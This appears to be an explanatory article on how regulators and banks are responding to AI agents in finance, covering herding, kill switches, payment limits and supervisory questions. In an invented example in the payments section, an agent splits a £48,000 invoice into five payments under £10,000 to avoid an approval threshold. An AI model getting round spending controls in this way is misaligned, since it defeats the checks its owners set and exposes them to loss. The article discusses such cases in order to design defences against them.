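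The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work could explore several remedies, including a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She did not propose a rule. Banking Exchange described the kill switches as a way for firms to halt AI-driven activity, but a switch inside one firm would do little if 50 firms were selling at once.

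US exchanges already halt trading when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A halt aimed at AI could in principle stop only the agents, but an exchange would need to know which orders came from them. That is difficult when an agent decides what to sell and an ordinary program sends the order. Stopping the agents should help prices recover if they are selling more than they are buying, but it could deepen the fall if they are mostly buying. For example, if a market has 100 sell orders and 100 buy orders, and agents placed 10 of the sell orders and 30 of the buy orders, removing the agents' orders would leave 90 sell orders and 70 buy orders.

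Another remedy Breeden mentioned is to build public policy aims into agents' objectives. A trading agent might, for instance, be instructed to sell more slowly in a stressed market. A firm that did this alone would get worse prices than its rivals, so the idea probably needs a rule that applies to all firms. Supervisors would then have to test whether the agents followed the instruction in a real panic, when doing so would cost their owners the most.

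Breeden also said that human approval was unlikely to be realistic "for all agent actions". Seers (2026), reporting on the speech for Reuters, described this as a change after years in which the authorities had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden was a little more tentative, saying that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

### Payments that stay under the limit

In her speech, Breeden asked how people can safely authorise an agent to make several transactions. An invented example shows why a limit on each payment is not enough. A company lets an agent make supplier payments of up to £10,000 without approval. The agent has to pay a £48,000 invoice by Friday, but the manager who approves larger payments is away. The agent splits the invoice into five slightly different payments, each below £10,000, and sends them all.

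An employee who did this would know they were dodging a rule, but the agent may just have found a way to meet the deadline. The FSB warns about this kind of unexpected interpretation. The supplier receives the right amount, so nobody complains, and the company may not discover that its limit doesn't work until an agent pays a fraudulent invoice the same way.

A technical fault can also make the agent pay the same invoice repeatedly. Suppose the agent correctly pays an invoice for £9,600, but the bank's confirmation is slow to arrive. The agent assumes the payment failed and tries again every minute. After an hour it has sent 60 payments worth £576,000, each within its permission.

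| Control | £48,000 invoice split into five payments | £9,600 invoice paid every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for payments over £10,000 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Approval for invoices over £10,000 | Stops it before any money leaves | Misses it |
| Block on payments with the same supplier, invoice and amount | Misses it, because the amounts differ | Stops the second payment |
| Limit of £25,000 a day for each agent | Stops the third payment, but the agent can finish over the next two days | Stops the third payment, but allows two more the next day |
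| Daily report to a manager | Reveals it after the money has gone | Reveals it after the money has gone |

The invoice rule and the block on duplicates together stop both mistakes. Neither would stop a criminal who sent five false invoices for different amounts under £10,000, so the company should keep the daily limit to cap its losses. All these controls have to be built into the payment system, where the agent can't change or ignore them. Knight Capital's account limit didn't help because it had no connection to the router.

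Banks also need a daily limit on their agents' combined payments. If a bank runs 200 such agents, each with a daily limit of £25,000, together they can send £5 million a day without any agent exceeding its limit. That may be fine if their mistakes are unrelated, but if all 200 receive the same faulty update, the bank could lose most of that amount before anyone intervenes.

Lowering the £10,000 threshold could make human review worse. Suppose the company makes 40 payments a day over £10,000 and 400 over £1,000. One employee working eight hours would have 12 minutes to review each payment at the higher threshold and 72 seconds at the lower one. Given how quickly people's attention fell in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the higher threshold with a daily limit may catch more errors.

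The same problem affects consumers. Breeden noted that AI agents still mostly recommend purchases and leave payment to people, but companies are working to automate that step. Someone who asks an agent to "refill my fridge" is agreeing to a task, and may not have a number of payments in mind. A spending limit for the whole task would protect them better than a limit on each purchase. It would not settle who pays when the agent orders the wrong things, which Breeden listed among the questions regulators and industry standards still have to answer.

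### What supervisors asked banks

By June, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and identity checks, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners also asked about kill switches, suppliers' subcontractors and plans for when a system fails. A central concern was whether AI tools could reach data beyond their authorised limits. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and had not yet tried to restrict particular uses.

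By October the reported questions were more clearly about agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, drew on six people whom it did not name. Two of them said the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, were asking:

- what limits banks place on agents, and how they monitor and approve agents' actions
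- whether banks can trace an agent's decisions afterwards
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- whether people remain involved in important decisions
- how a bank would shut an autonomous system down

The three agencies declined to comment, so the public can't tell how many banks received these questions or how well they answered. A bank could answer most of the questions by describing its procedures. Examiners would learn more by asking it to demonstrate a shutdown, something Knight had no procedure for.

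Three unnamed people told Reuters that supervisors in Europe, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The supervisors feared that rapid advances in AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank, also unnamed, worried about major damage within six months. One executive's worry can't support a forecast, but it suggests that some bankers shared the supervisors' concern.

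Breeden had explained some of the reasoning in June. AI is finding many weaknesses in banks' software, and firms must fix them before attackers use them. A hurried fix can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. Breeden therefore wanted supervisors to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely, and to plan for recovery as well as prevention.

Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as an example. This would work best if the two banks didn't depend on the same suppliers. She also raised the possibility of requiring important firms to keep completely separate backup systems or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. Both would be expensive, and a bank would bear the full cost itself, though other banks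 would also benefit from a more stable system.

### Advice, binding rules and the industry's objections

When the FSB (2026) published the draft, it said it did not intend the practices as an international standard. It had not designed them for the recent risks from the most advanced AI models, though some would help. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors. It suggests that financial firms compare their own arrangements with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. Voluntary advice can put pressure on banks in this way, because a bank that ignored it would struggle to defend itself after a failure.

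Banks' existing obligations also cover AI. CNA reported that US supervisors were relying on consumer protection law and on their frameworks for model risk and outside suppliers. Managing model risk means testing a model before use, having people who did not build it challenge it, and checking its results afterwards. This suits a credit-scoring model, which produces one answer that a bank can later check against whether the borrower repaid. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes 20 steps and gains a new tool halfway through the year. Much of the US framework is supervisory guidance, which does not itself have the force of law, although supervisors can act against a bank they consider unsafe. The three agencies said in April that they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no duties, but agencies often issue one before deciding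 whether to write new rules.

Britain has so far made a similar choice. On 19 October the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published examples of good and poor practice without proposing new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Firms remain responsible for how their use of AI affects customers, and senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks in their own areas. UK regulators can penalise managers personally for failing to do so, which makes it harder for them to blame the software. The threat of a penalty also gives managers a reason to check whether human review is only nominal, since the FCA expects human oversight to be more than a "box-ticking exercise".

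The industry mainly argues that detailed rules would go out of date or fit badly. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach based on principles, proportionate to the risk and neutral between technologies. It objected to turning the FSB's case studies into requirements. A requirement based on the fraud case could go wrong, because analysts can approve a handful of new rules a week but not millions of payments. GFMA also welcomed the FSB's point that avoiding AI has its own risks, such as missing fraud that a better system would catch.

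The payment example partly supports the industry's case. A limit on an agent's total payments would also work on an ordinary program with a fault, so a bank doesn't need a special AI rule to require one. But broad principles work only if firms follow them. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems. As with Knight in 2012, this suggests poor compliance more than a missing rule, and closer supervision may be a better answer than more duties.

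Some US officials worried more about weakening existing rules. In November 2025, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he feared the country would "lower our guardrails" too far as finance adopted AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). His concern and GFMA's are compatible up to a point, since a regulator can keep existing protections without adding detailed rules for each new kind of model.

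Leaving the details to each firm is harder to defend when the risk comes from many firms acting together. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". A bank can supervise its own agent well and still not know that 30 competitors use the same model, so it cannot judge how many of them would sell, or fail, at the same time. Supervisors can find out which banks share a model by asking them. US examiners were already asking banks whether they used AI developed in China, according to the Khaleej Times report. If they asked every bank for the name and version of each model behind its important functions, they could estimate how many banks one faulty update would affect.
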